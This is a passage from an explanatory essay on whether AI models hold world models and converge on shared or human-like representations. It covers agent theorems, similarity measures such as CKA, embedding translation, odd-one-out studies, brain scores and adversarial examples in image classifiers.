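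*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the surroundings fixed and varies the goals, so its theorem is a closer counterpart to the frog. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that researchers use "world model" for many things, including learned simulators and programs that generate video. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of estimates, one for each probability $q$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

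They assume a world with finitely many states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state completely, has at least two actions, and faces probabilities that never change. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of each probability $q$, and the error of the estimate is at most

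$$\sqrt{\frac{2q(1-q)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For example, suppose a lever opens a door with probability 0.2 and the agent is at least 90% as successful as the best possible agent. If the agent can handle goals of 101 steps, we can infer the probability from its choices to within about 0.06. If it can handle goals of 1,001 steps, we can infer it to within about 0.02.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, one could ask it to choose, before pulling the lever 100 times, whether to aim for at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A good agent will switch its choice when $k$ is near 20, which shows that the lever works about a fifth of the time.

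But Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next moment needn't reveal anything useful about the probabilities, even if it is optimal. To open a door at once, it only has to know which lever is more likely to work, whether the chances are 90% and 10% or 51% and 50%. Imperfect agents may also miss rare events. The theorem unrealistically assumes that the agent observes everything, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to worlds that the agent observes only in part, and to less general agents.

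These theorems don't refute Hoffman. The states in the 2025 theorem could be the agent's own percepts, in which case the agent would only need to know which percepts follow which actions. Hoffman already says that organisms learn this without knowing what happens in the world behind their interface.

### Correct predictions in unfamiliar terms

A model can predict correctly and still use variables that humans don't use. Suppose a network distinguishes a hundred levels of salinity, gives each a code number at random, and keeps a table of how rain or sunshine changes one code into another. It will predict every change correctly, but its codes for levels 40 and 41 may be no more alike than its codes for levels 40 and 90, and it has no single variable that rises as the water gets saltier. The theorems apply equally to this network and to one that stores salinity on a scale, because they concern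 what can be worked out from an agent's choices, not how the agent stores the information.

They do guarantee a kind of translation, because the experimenter describes the goals in their own terms, such as "the door is open", and recovers the probabilities in the same terms. But this works only for states the experimenter can already describe. If the network also relies on a pattern nobody has noticed, this method will miss it.

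The simulated organisms had only two colours and no room for a table of a hundred codes, so they had to group the quantities. Their many goals determined which grouping worked best. A machine with plenty of memory is under less pressure to group things as we do, even if it has just as many goals.

Researchers could separate these influences by training networks on the same artificial world while varying the number of goals, how much the goals differ and how much each network can store. Some networks would have to use one representation for every goal, while others could switch between representations. Researchers would then measure whether the internal states preserve the order of a quantity such as salinity, and whether a network can quickly learn a new goal. If Berke and colleagues are right, networks should come to preserve this order as their goals become more varied, especially if they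 can't switch. If networks with many varied goals still mixed salinity with other features so thoroughly that it couldn't be recovered, Hoffman's position would be much stronger. The artificial world should also have several features, including some that affect none of the goals, because the argument from many goals gives no reason to expect networks to represent those.

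## Are AI models becoming alike inside?

An agent's choices can reveal what it knows about its surroundings, but not how it stores that knowledge. To find out whether networks store knowledge in similar ways, researchers have to compare their internal states. In 2024, Huh and colleagues reported that these states become more alike as models become more capable. Other groups have since repeated the measurements with larger datasets, newer models and stricter statistics. They confirm that capable models arrange things in roughly the same way, but disagree about how much of the finer structure is shared.

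### Measuring similarity between two networks

Researchers compare two networks by how each arranges the same items relative to one another. Comparing the networks' lists of numbers directly is no use, because the seventh number in one list does not correspond to the seventh in the other, and the lists may differ in length.

Suppose that two networks represent five animals. Real networks use hundreds or thousands of numbers for each item, but here each network stores only one:

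| | Wolf | Dog | Cat | Goldfish | Shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| Network B | 0 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 15 |

Huh and colleagues mainly used *nearest-neighbour overlap*. For each item, one finds its $k$ nearest neighbours in each network and works out what fraction of them the two networks share. The score is the average over all items. With $k=2$, the animals give:

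| Animal | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Fraction shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Dog, cat | 1 |
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, goldfish | 0.5 |
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, goldfish | 0.5 |
| Goldfish | Shark, cat | Cat, dog | 0.5 |
| Shark | Goldfish, cat | Goldfish, cat | 1 |

The average is $3.5/5=0.7$. Even two networks that picked neighbours at random would score 0.5 on average, because each animal has only four possible neighbours. With $n$ items, the chance level is $k/(n-1)$.

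The overlap depends only on which items are neighbours, not on how far apart they are. A *global* measure compares all the distances at once. The simplest is the correlation between the two networks' distances for all ten pairs of animals, which here is about 0.74. If the shark were at 100 instead of 15 in network B, every animal would keep the same neighbours, so the overlap would stay at 0.7, but the correlation would fall to about 0.59.

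The best-known global measure is *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. For each network, it tabulates how similar every item is to every other and subtracts the averages. It then measures how closely the two networks' tables match. A score of 1 means the tables are the same apart from overall scale. Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred neighbour overlap partly because it may not matter whether two networks agree on exactly how different unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates.

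### The 2024 measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image-processing networks, or vision models, on 1,000 photographs of places. They grouped the models by how many of 19 image-classification tasks each could do nearly as well as the best model. Models that did well on more tasks had more neighbours in common, while the representations of weaker models varied much more. Some of the 78 had learned from artificial images, so the weak and strong models may have differed in training data as well as ability.

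Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models. They gave the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. They then tested whether pictures that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

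The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. Language models whose neighbours matched more of those of DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without captions, also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

The scores were low. With $k=10$, even the highest score of 0.16 means that the two models shared, on average, only one or two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. That is still well above the chance level of $10/1023$, or about 0.01, so the agreement is real.

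Agreement also depended on what the vision models had learned from. CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures, agreed with language models more than the other vision models did. They lost some of this agreement after further training to sort pictures into categories.

### Why large models look alike by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that some measures of similarity give higher scores to larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. One reason involves the networks' width and the other their depth.

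A network's width is the length of its lists of numbers. Suppose that one network stores $d_x$ random numbers for each of $n$ items, and that another, unrelated network stores $d_y$. Any number from the first will vary slightly in step with any number from the second, purely by accident. There are $d_x d_y$ such pairs of numbers, and CKA adds up the squares of all these accidental relationships. If each number varies by a standard amount, the total is on average

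$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

CKA then divides by a measure of how much each network's own numbers vary together, but this doesn't remove the problem. If both networks have width $d$ and their numbers are independent draws from a bell curve, the chance score on $n$ items is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 items, two random networks of width 1,024 would score about 0.5, and two of width 4,096 would score about 0.8.

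Depth matters because researchers usually search for the best-matching pair of layers. Comparing a 12-layer network with a 24-layer one gives 288 pairs, while comparing two 40-layer networks gives 1,600. The highest of 1,600 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 288. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so their scores can rise with size for both reasons.

Gröger and colleagues correct for this with a shuffling test:

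1. Calculate the score for the real pairs of pictures and captions, including the search for the best layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random caption, and repeat the whole calculation, using the same shuffled order for every layer.
3. Do this many times, and find the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Rescale the real score $s$ so that anything up to $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

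$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, if the real score is 0.6 and $\tau$ is 0.5, the corrected score is only 0.2.

They applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 image-text pairs as Huh and colleagues had. For each measure, they calculated how strongly similarity was correlated with the language models' ability, before and after the correction:

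| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (how well one arrangement fits the other after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The correction hardly affects neighbour overlap because its chance level, $10/1023$, doesn't depend on the networks' width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of global convergence, but that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. The models don't agree on how far away those neighbours are. When the researchers used a version of CKA that gives weight only to short distances, no agreement remained after the correction.

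The figures in the table are correlations with ability, not similarity scores. A correlation of 0.85 means that overlap rises fairly steadily as language models improve, but the overlap could still stay close to 0.16 or below. The correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are also consistent with a weak global trend.

### Which items are related, and how closely

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a measure that is global but also ignores distances. It is based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects all the items. With $n$ items, the tree has $n-1$ links, and the score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share.

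In the animal example, both networks have the same tree, which links wolf to dog, dog to cat, cat to goldfish, and goldfish to shark. The tree overlap is therefore 1, even though the neighbour overlap is 0.7 and most of the distances differ between the two networks.

You et al. tested 204 vision-language pairs, the same number as Gröger et al., with the same shuffling correction. In every pair, the two models' minimum spanning trees overlapped more than chance would explain, and the overlap generally rose with model size. The researchers conclude that the convergence isn't only local. However, a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. The tree is therefore partly a local measure too, which may be why the two scores rank the model pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968).

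They also tested distances by giving less weight to a shared link when its relative length differed between the two networks. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained as they made this penalty stricter.

| Weight lost by a link whose length differs by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 61% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Over 99.9% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

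Some drop in the scores was inevitable because the test was stricter. But the trend for larger models to be more similar also weakened, at both the local and the global scale. Models seem to be much more alike in which things they group together than in how close they place them.

To explain this, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that a network represents each thing as a combination of a few attributes, so "dog" might combine "furry", "four-legged" and "pet". If capable networks agree on which attributes each thing has but weight them differently, things that share many attributes will be neighbours in every network, but the exact distances will vary. In the animal example, network B might give more weight to "pet" than network A does, which would bring the goldfish closer to the dog and the cat.

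To test this, they used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's list of numbers as a combination of a few active features. The features from different models often matched better than the original lists did. This supports the explanation, though it doesn't show that the features correspond to attributes a person would recognise.

### Translating between text models without paired examples

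If two networks arrange things similarly enough, researchers should be able to translate between them using the arrangements alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) for text-embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers so that a computer can search for passages with similar meanings.

Their method, vec2vec, takes lists from one model for a million passages and lists from another model for a million different passages. It never receives the same passage from both models. It learns to convert each model's lists into a common form and then into the other model's lists, and training rewards it for meeting four conditions:

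- A list converted into the common form and back into its own model's form should stay the same.
- A list translated into the other model's form and back again should also stay the same.
- A second network, trained to spot translations, should be unable to tell translated lists from real ones.
- Passages that are similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

Jha and colleagues tested each translation by finding which of 8,192 real lists from the second model was closest to it, then checking whether that list belonged to the same passage. Some of the models had the same underlying network, BERT, and for these pairs copying the list unchanged was right at least 99% of the time. Pairs with different underlying networks are a better test, because copying almost never worked for them. On those pairs, vec2vec was right between 82% and 100% of the time.

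This is stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the method could not have found the right passages if the arrangements had little in common. The distances don't have to match exactly, since the translator can stretch and bend one arrangement to fit the other.

The translator, which had learned from search questions and answers taken from Wikipedia, was less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. On patient records, its accuracy fell from 99% to 60% for one pair of models and from 84% to 1% for another. Even for the second pair it did better than chance, since the right list ranked about 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th for random guessing.

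The Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed by Jha and colleagues, is in one respect narrower than the original, because it covers only networks with the same training objective and the same kind of data. All of these models learned from human writing, so the result doesn't show whether what they share reflects the structure of the world or only the structure of what people write.

### Captions that match their pictures

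Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the Platonic hypothesis is wrong. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, he points out that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. Most of what we see is much harder to put into words, which is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogues.

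The 2024 measurements partly support him. When Huh and colleagues gave language models longer, more detailed captions, their agreement with vision models rose, so the score depends on how well the text matches the picture.

Efros later helped to test the hypothesis. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that a collection of 1,024 pictures was too small. In a small collection, the nearest thing to a photograph of a car may be some other vehicle, and a vision model and a language model will both pick it because there is nothing better. In a collection of millions, the two models may find good but different matches, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

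The researchers therefore looked for neighbours of the same 1,024 items in much larger collections. For DINOv2 and a language model called OpenLLaMA, the overlap nearly vanished:

| Collection searched | Overlap, ten neighbours | Overlap, one neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million items | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Larger collections make the test harder for any pair of models, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items as neighbours, the overlap between vision and language also stayed stable at every collection size. Ten items out of 1,024 is about 1% too, so Koepke and colleagues argue that what Gröger and colleagues call local agreement is agreement about broad categories.

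They also checked whether language models still agree more with vision models as they improve, using 55 language models, some of them recent. When they measured ability by tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' agreement with the vision model DINOv2 levelled off. The upward trend partly continued when they measured ability by text prediction or a test of common sense. They kept the vision models fixed, so stronger vision models might raise the limit.

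Vision and language models might still agree if they had the same information. If a caption gives the make of a car but not its pose, a language model that has only the caption can't match the car to another in the same pose. The weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis allows for such differences, since it predicts agreement only up to a limit set by the information the inputs share.

To see whether missing information was the problem, Koepke and colleagues gave language models captions of up to 500 words for pictures of everyday things. Agreement with vision models stopped rising somewhere between 100 and 250 words. At that point, the CKA score between vision and language models was 83–92% of the score between two vision models. On a stricter measure, which compares the order of all the distances, the figure was only 51–58%. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of model organise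 fine details differently. Missing information may still explain part of the gap, because even 500 words leave out most of what a photograph shows.

Efros is right that the choice of data made vision and language models look more alike than they are in general. But the matching captions alone can't explain why better language models resembled vision models more closely, since every language model was given the same captions. The evidence fits a modest form of convergence, in which capable models come to share broad categories. Phillip Isola, one of Huh's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine that the aim of science is to find what things have in common, and that similarities between models explain more than their differences.

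### What a shared arrangement is about

Landau and Keren argue that even if two networks agreed perfectly on both neighbours and distances, this wouldn't show what their states represent, because of Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose that in both networks, dogs produce a certain state, and so does an occasional horse in bad light. If the state means "dog", the horse has been misclassified, but if it means "dog, or horse in bad light", there is no mistake. Every similarity score is the same in both cases, because the measures use only the networks' states and can't identify which ones are mistakes.

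A similar problem arises even without mistakes. A dog reflects light, the light reaches a camera, and the camera produces a pattern of pixels that is fed to a network. The network's state correlates with every step in this chain. Two networks might therefore agree because both represent dogs, or because both represent the pixel patterns that dogs usually produce.

Teleosemantics, the view that a state's function determines what it represents, offers a way to choose between these meanings. In Nicholas Shea's version, a state can get its function from design as well as from evolution or learning, and how the rest of the system uses the state also matters.

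For example, engineers might put the same network into two products. In one, the state opens a dog flap, so opening it for a horse is a failure. In the other, the state makes a camera brighten dark, furry shapes, so responding to a horse in bad light is a success. The two copies have the same internal arrangement, but on a function-based theory their states may come to mean different things. Landau and Keren therefore recommend tracing which later parts of a model use a state, and how that use contributes to success or failure at a task.

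They also suggest that Gröger and colleagues' results show that the disjunction problem causes difficulties in practice, because larger models offer more opportunities for accidental correlations. This seems to confuse two problems. The shuffling test can remove similarities that arise by chance, but the correlation between the state and horses in bad light isn't due to chance, so shuffling wouldn't reveal whether the state means "dog".

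The force of the objection depends on what the Platonic hypothesis claims. Landau and Keren accept that it can be read as claiming only that models converge on the same statistical description of their data. Similarity measures can support that claim without showing what any state is about. But Huh and colleagues also compare their hypothesis to the view that successful scientific theories get closer and closer to the truth about the world. On that reading, it matters a great deal whether the models' states are about dogs or pixels.

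### Separating a shared world from shared data

Models may agree because they learned about the same world or because they trained on the same data. According to Quanta Magazine's article, stronger models trained on the same dataset may be more alike only because they are better at learning its quirks. Agreement between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that the shared world is the cause, and agreement between models trained on different kinds of data is better still. However, people chose and recorded both the pictures and the text that current models learn from.

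The results on word frequency fit either explanation. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models represent common words more similarly than rare ones. Common words may give models more evidence about the things the words describe. Their use may also vary less from one dataset to another.

Simulated worlds give researchers more control. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict how a simulated scene would change after an action, such as pushing a block or pulling a rope. The predicting networks all had the same design, but each received its images through a different vision model, which stayed fixed during training. When the vision models were transformers, the design behind most language models, the predicting networks generally became more alike as they trained. The network that used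 a ResNet, an older design, stayed different from the others. It was also much worse at some tasks, so either the ResNet's design or the network's lack of ability could explain the difference.

All of these networks trained on the same simulated scenes, so the experiment can't separate the influence of the world from that of the data. Most of the vision models had also learned from photographs that people took. A similar experiment could separate the two influences if researchers trained every part of each network from scratch and made two sets of recordings of the same simulated world, each with a deliberate quirk. For example, cups might always stand on the left in one set and next to something red in the other. The researchers would train small and large networks on each set, then test them all on new scenes with neither quirk.

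One set could even use a camera and the other sonar. Because the researchers would know exactly what each sensor can detect, they could avoid Efros's objection by limiting the test to information that both sensors provide. They would also need to correct the scores for chance and use enough scenes to test fine details as well as broad categories.

If larger networks became more alike even when they were trained on different datasets, the shared world would be the better explanation. The agreement would come from the data if only networks trained on the same dataset became more alike, and if they grouped cups with red things or with other things on the left.

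## Do machine concepts match human ones?

Even if larger networks become more alike, they could all differ from people in the same way. Standard image classifiers, for example, rely more on texture than shape, whereas people rely more on shape. Researchers therefore also compare networks with people directly.

### The odd-one-out task

In the *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object provides a context for comparing the first two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. If the third object is a table, the tomato and milk belong together as food. If it is a glass of wine, the milk may go with the wine instead.

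Most of the studies use THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, from aardvarks to zucchini. According to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), 12,340 people have made 4.7 million choices about these objects. That is less than half a per cent of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three, so researchers fit a model that predicts the rest. The model gives each object a weight of zero or more on each of a few dozen dimensions. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of two objects is the sum, over all dimensions, of the product of their weights. The probability that someone pairs objects $i$ and $j$ and leaves out $k$ is then

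$$P(i,j)=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}.$$

Some made-up weights on two dimensions show how this works:

| | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 2 | 0 |
| Milk | 2 | 1.5 |
| Wine | 1 | 2 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

Tomato and milk have a similarity of 4, and neither has anything in common with the table, so people should pair them about 96% of the time. If wine replaces the table, that should fall to about 26%, because milk and wine have a similarity of 5 and people should pair those two about 71% of the time.

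In real studies, a computer finds the weights that best predict human choices, and people then try to name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it. Researchers can do the same with a network's choices and compare the two sets of dimensions.

People shown the same three objects often choose differently, so no model can predict every choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives the highest achievable accuracy on THINGS as about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing.

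### Where language models and image classifiers differ from people

Changde Du and colleagues applied the method to chatbots in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025). According to Ramidi and Scharp, the study compared people's choices with those of ChatGPT-3.5, which takes only text as input, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. The researchers recovered 66 dimensions for each. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "fine-grained pattern".

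The models grouped objects on a somewhat different basis from people. China Daily (2025) reports that people considered both what an object looks like and what it is, while language models relied more on labels and abstract concepts. Models that take in images made choices closer to people's. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) describes a similar gap for LLaMA3-70B, a text-only model. Its choices fell short of the human ceiling, and it differed from people on dimensions that depend on vision.

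Image classifiers represent pictures more by appearance, and less by what things are, than people do. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, studied VGG-16, an older network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. For 20 million sets of three pictures, they used the similarities between the network's internal states to work out which picture it would choose as the odd one out. They recovered 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. People's dimensions mostly concerned what things are, such as food or technology. Many more of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, such as being round or green, or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same bias, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures.

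The researchers' table of similarities between objects for VGG-16 correlated at 0.55 with the one for people. Some pairs of dimensions matched better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but even these could be misleading. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, but it had high values for some cages and pieces of mesh, and very low values for some animals that scored highly on the corresponding human dimension.

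Two standard ways of inspecting a network had not revealed this. Mahner and colleagues highlighted the parts of a picture that affected a dimension and generated new pictures that scored highly on it, and the results of both fitted the names that people had given the dimensions. The cages showed up only in the direct comparison with people. So the fact that people can easily name a chatbot's dimensions is also fairly weak evidence that the chatbot has the concepts they name.

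The network also often made the same choice as people for different reasons. The researchers removed one dimension at a time and measured how much this changed the predicted choice. In a sizeable share of cases where the choices agreed, different dimensions mattered most for people and for the network.

A model that learns only from text therefore groups things more abstractly than people do, and a network that learns only from labelled photographs groups them more by appearance. The middle position would predict this, since people learn from both sight and language.

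### Do the dimensions that networks share match ours?

If networks converge on human concepts, the features they share should be more human-like than the features specific to each. Mahner, Lam and colleagues tested this on 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). They described each model by 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. They then showed people the pictures with the highest weights on a dimension and asked what the pictures had in common.

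People found no clear pattern 78% of the time in the dimensions most particular to one model, compared with 4% of the time in the most widely shared dimensions. Of those widely shared dimensions, 80% grouped pictures at least partly by the kind of thing they showed. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions also correctly predicted 42% of people's odd-one-out choices, compared with 37% for the other half.

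The direction of this result supports the convergence view, but 42% is only about a quarter of the way from guessing to the human ceiling. The less widely shared dimensions contributed just as much as the widely shared ones to how each model arranged the pictures. Larger or more accurate models were no more likely to have widely shared dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that the models were built for tasks people find useful and that the pictures show everyday objects, both of which could make agreement with people more likely.

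### Training networks on human judgments

A network may also have the information it needs to choose as people do, but weight it differently. Suppose one learner stores colour and shape as $(10c, s)$ and another stores them as $(c, 10s)$. Given a red square, a red circle and a blue square, the first pairs the two red things and the second pairs the two squares. Reweighting colour and shape is enough to make either learner choose as the other does.

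Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, which Nature published in 2025, used this idea to make vision models more human-like:

1. They took SigLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, and learned a linear transformation of its internal states that best predicted people's choices on THINGS. A linear transformation can only reweight and recombine the numbers already there. It raised the model's accuracy from 44% to 62%.
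2. They used this adjusted model, the "teacher", to make odd-one-out judgments about ten million sets of three ordinary photographs.
3. They trained other vision models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's judgments, including how uncertain it was.

To test the students, the researchers collected new judgments from 473 people at three levels of difficulty. The pictures showed three different kinds of thing (coarse), three things of the same kind (fine), or two of one kind and one of another (boundary). The table shows how often each model agreed with the majority judgment on the same pictures.

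| | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (ViT-B) | 36% | 46% | 89% |
| The same classifier after training | 68% | 60% | 94% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 58% | 90% |
| DINOv2 after training | 69% | 62% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 61% | 90% |
| One person, compared with the others | 62% | 66% | 89% |

All the models did well when two of the three pictures showed the same kind of thing. When the pictures showed three different kinds, the ordinary classifier performed close to chance. Its internal states for lizards, for example, were close to those for some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After the training, its internal states for lizards were closer to those for other animals.

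A trained model can agree with the majority more often than a single person does, because each person has quirks the majority doesn't share. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025 without this special training, agreed with the majority about as often as a person did on the coarse and boundary judgments. This is the best evidence here that broad training on text and images brings a model's groupings close to ours, although a model can match people's choices without having their reasons.

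Size alone did not improve the match with people. Before the extra training, the largest of three otherwise similar image classifiers predicted 35% of people's choices on THINGS, and the smallest predicted 39%. Training on pictures chosen to reflect human experience gave mixed results. Four networks trained on one such collection, Ecoset, matched people better than versions trained on the standard collection in only six of twelve comparisons.

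Only part of the ViT-B classifier's improvement from the training came from human judgments. Its score on the coarse judgments rose from 36% to 68% when it learned from a teacher that had been adjusted to match people, but it still rose to 56% with an unadjusted teacher. For DINOv2, the unadjusted teacher lowered the score from 57% to 49%, so the human judgments were essential.

The training also made the models better at other tasks. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four of them on ten sets of pictures, with only one labelled example of each category, and accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. The models also got better at tasks such as recognising dogs of some breeds after learning from dogs of other breeds. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people do not, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The gains were less consistent for blurred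 or noisy pictures and for drawings, where SigLIP models became slightly worse.

Human ways of grouping things therefore seem useful to a machine even when it isn't scored on resembling people. But ordinary training had not produced them to the same degree, so a network won't necessarily learn them just because they are useful.

### Comparisons with the brain

Researchers also compare networks with brain activity, which can differ from what people say. For *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy* (2019), Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues used objects that look like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug. People's visual cortex responded to the mug more as it did to a cow than as it did to an ordinary mug. Image networks classed the mug as inanimate, as people do when asked. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck,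 Costantino and colleagues, 2024) still describes this "animal bias" as a striking difference between brains and networks.

The networks matched people's judgments about the mug but not the activity in their visual cortex. Anyone who claims that a network represents things "as humans do" therefore has to say which human measure the network matches.

For language models, the usual measure is a *brain score*. Researchers give a person and a model the same story, then look for a linear formula that predicts the person's brain activity from the model's internal states. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies and concluded that larger and more capable models generally predict brain activity better.

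The studies they reviewed differ on why larger models score higher. As with CKA, a larger model may score higher just because its lists of numbers are longer. One group compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. After the group corrected for the length of the lists, larger models no longer had an advantage. Another group found that longer lists can lower the score if the model doesn't also perform better, so length can't be the whole explanation. A third found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, scored almost as well as models trained on billions.

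Even a high score that isn't due to length would be limited evidence of a match. The formula can use only the parts of a model that help to predict brain activity, so a model could score well and still have many features that no brain has.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

People and networks also respond differently to tiny changes in a picture. An attacker can adjust every pixel in a picture of a dog very slightly so that a classifier labels it a cat, while a person still sees the same dog. Researchers call such pictures *adversarial examples*.

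Small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can put on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that a simple classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and that the weights have an average size of 0.01. If an attacker moves every number by 0.03 in whichever direction does the most damage, the total changes by

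$$3072\times 0.01\times 0.03\approx 0.92,$$

which may be enough to change the answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Deep networks are more complicated, but they have a similar weakness.

One might think that these errors are just noise in the network. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued otherwise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Let $y$ be $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for a dog, and let a feature $f$ assign a number to each picture $x$. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the right answer:

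$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0.$$

It is *robustly* useful if this remains true after an attacker makes the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0.$$

For instance, a feature might average $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, but an attacker might be able to shift it by 3 without changing the picture in a way that a person would notice. Such a feature is useful on ordinary pictures, but the attacker can reverse what it indicates.

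Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks really use features like this:

1. They took pictures from ten categories and altered each one slightly until a trained network put it in a particular wrong category. Every picture from a given category got the same wrong answer, so all the dogs might become "cats".
2. They labelled the altered pictures with the wrong answers. To a person, the result was a collection of clear photographs with entirely wrong labels.
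3. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

A learner that relied on what people see would have learned to call dogs cats and would have got nearly every test picture wrong. The new network got about 44% right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. It must have learned patterns in the tiny alterations that also occur in pictures of real cats.

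These features are among the clearest examples of alien representations. But the training and test pictures came from the same collection, so some of the features could depend more on how people chose, took or compressed the pictures than on what cats look like.

### Can a classifier make human-looking mistakes?

If a classifier relied on the same features as people, an attacker could get it to call a dog a cat only by making the dog look more like a cat to people. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan reported something close to this in 2024. Their classifier takes several versions of a picture at different resolutions and combines the answers from several of its layers. When they altered a picture to change the classifier's answer, the alterations often looked to people like the new answer. The classifier also got 48% of attacked pictures right on a test with 100 categories, without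 having trained on attacked pictures.

Jie Zhang and colleagues re-examined the classifier later that year and concluded that it was not robust. They found that its randomness and its way of combining answers had mostly kept search programs from finding the damaging changes. Fort replied in January 2025 that an error in the group's code had allowed larger changes than the test's rules permit. A corrected attack still removed most of the robustness that he and Lakshminarayanan had reported.

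The alterations that made sense to people are some evidence that working at several resolutions gives a network more human concepts. But attackers could also find alterations that fooled the classifier and meant nothing to people, which weakens that claim.

The best defences usually train a network on attacked pictures. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on attacked pictures in a ten-category test. Ordinary networks get almost every unaltered picture in that test right. Bartoldson's team also estimated that people would get only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because some attacks really change what a picture shows, so a perfect score would not be a sign of human-like vision. Training on human judgments improved results on ImageNet-A, but those photographs are unaltered, so the improvement doesn't show whether such training also protects against small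 deliberate changes.

### What would count as a deeper match

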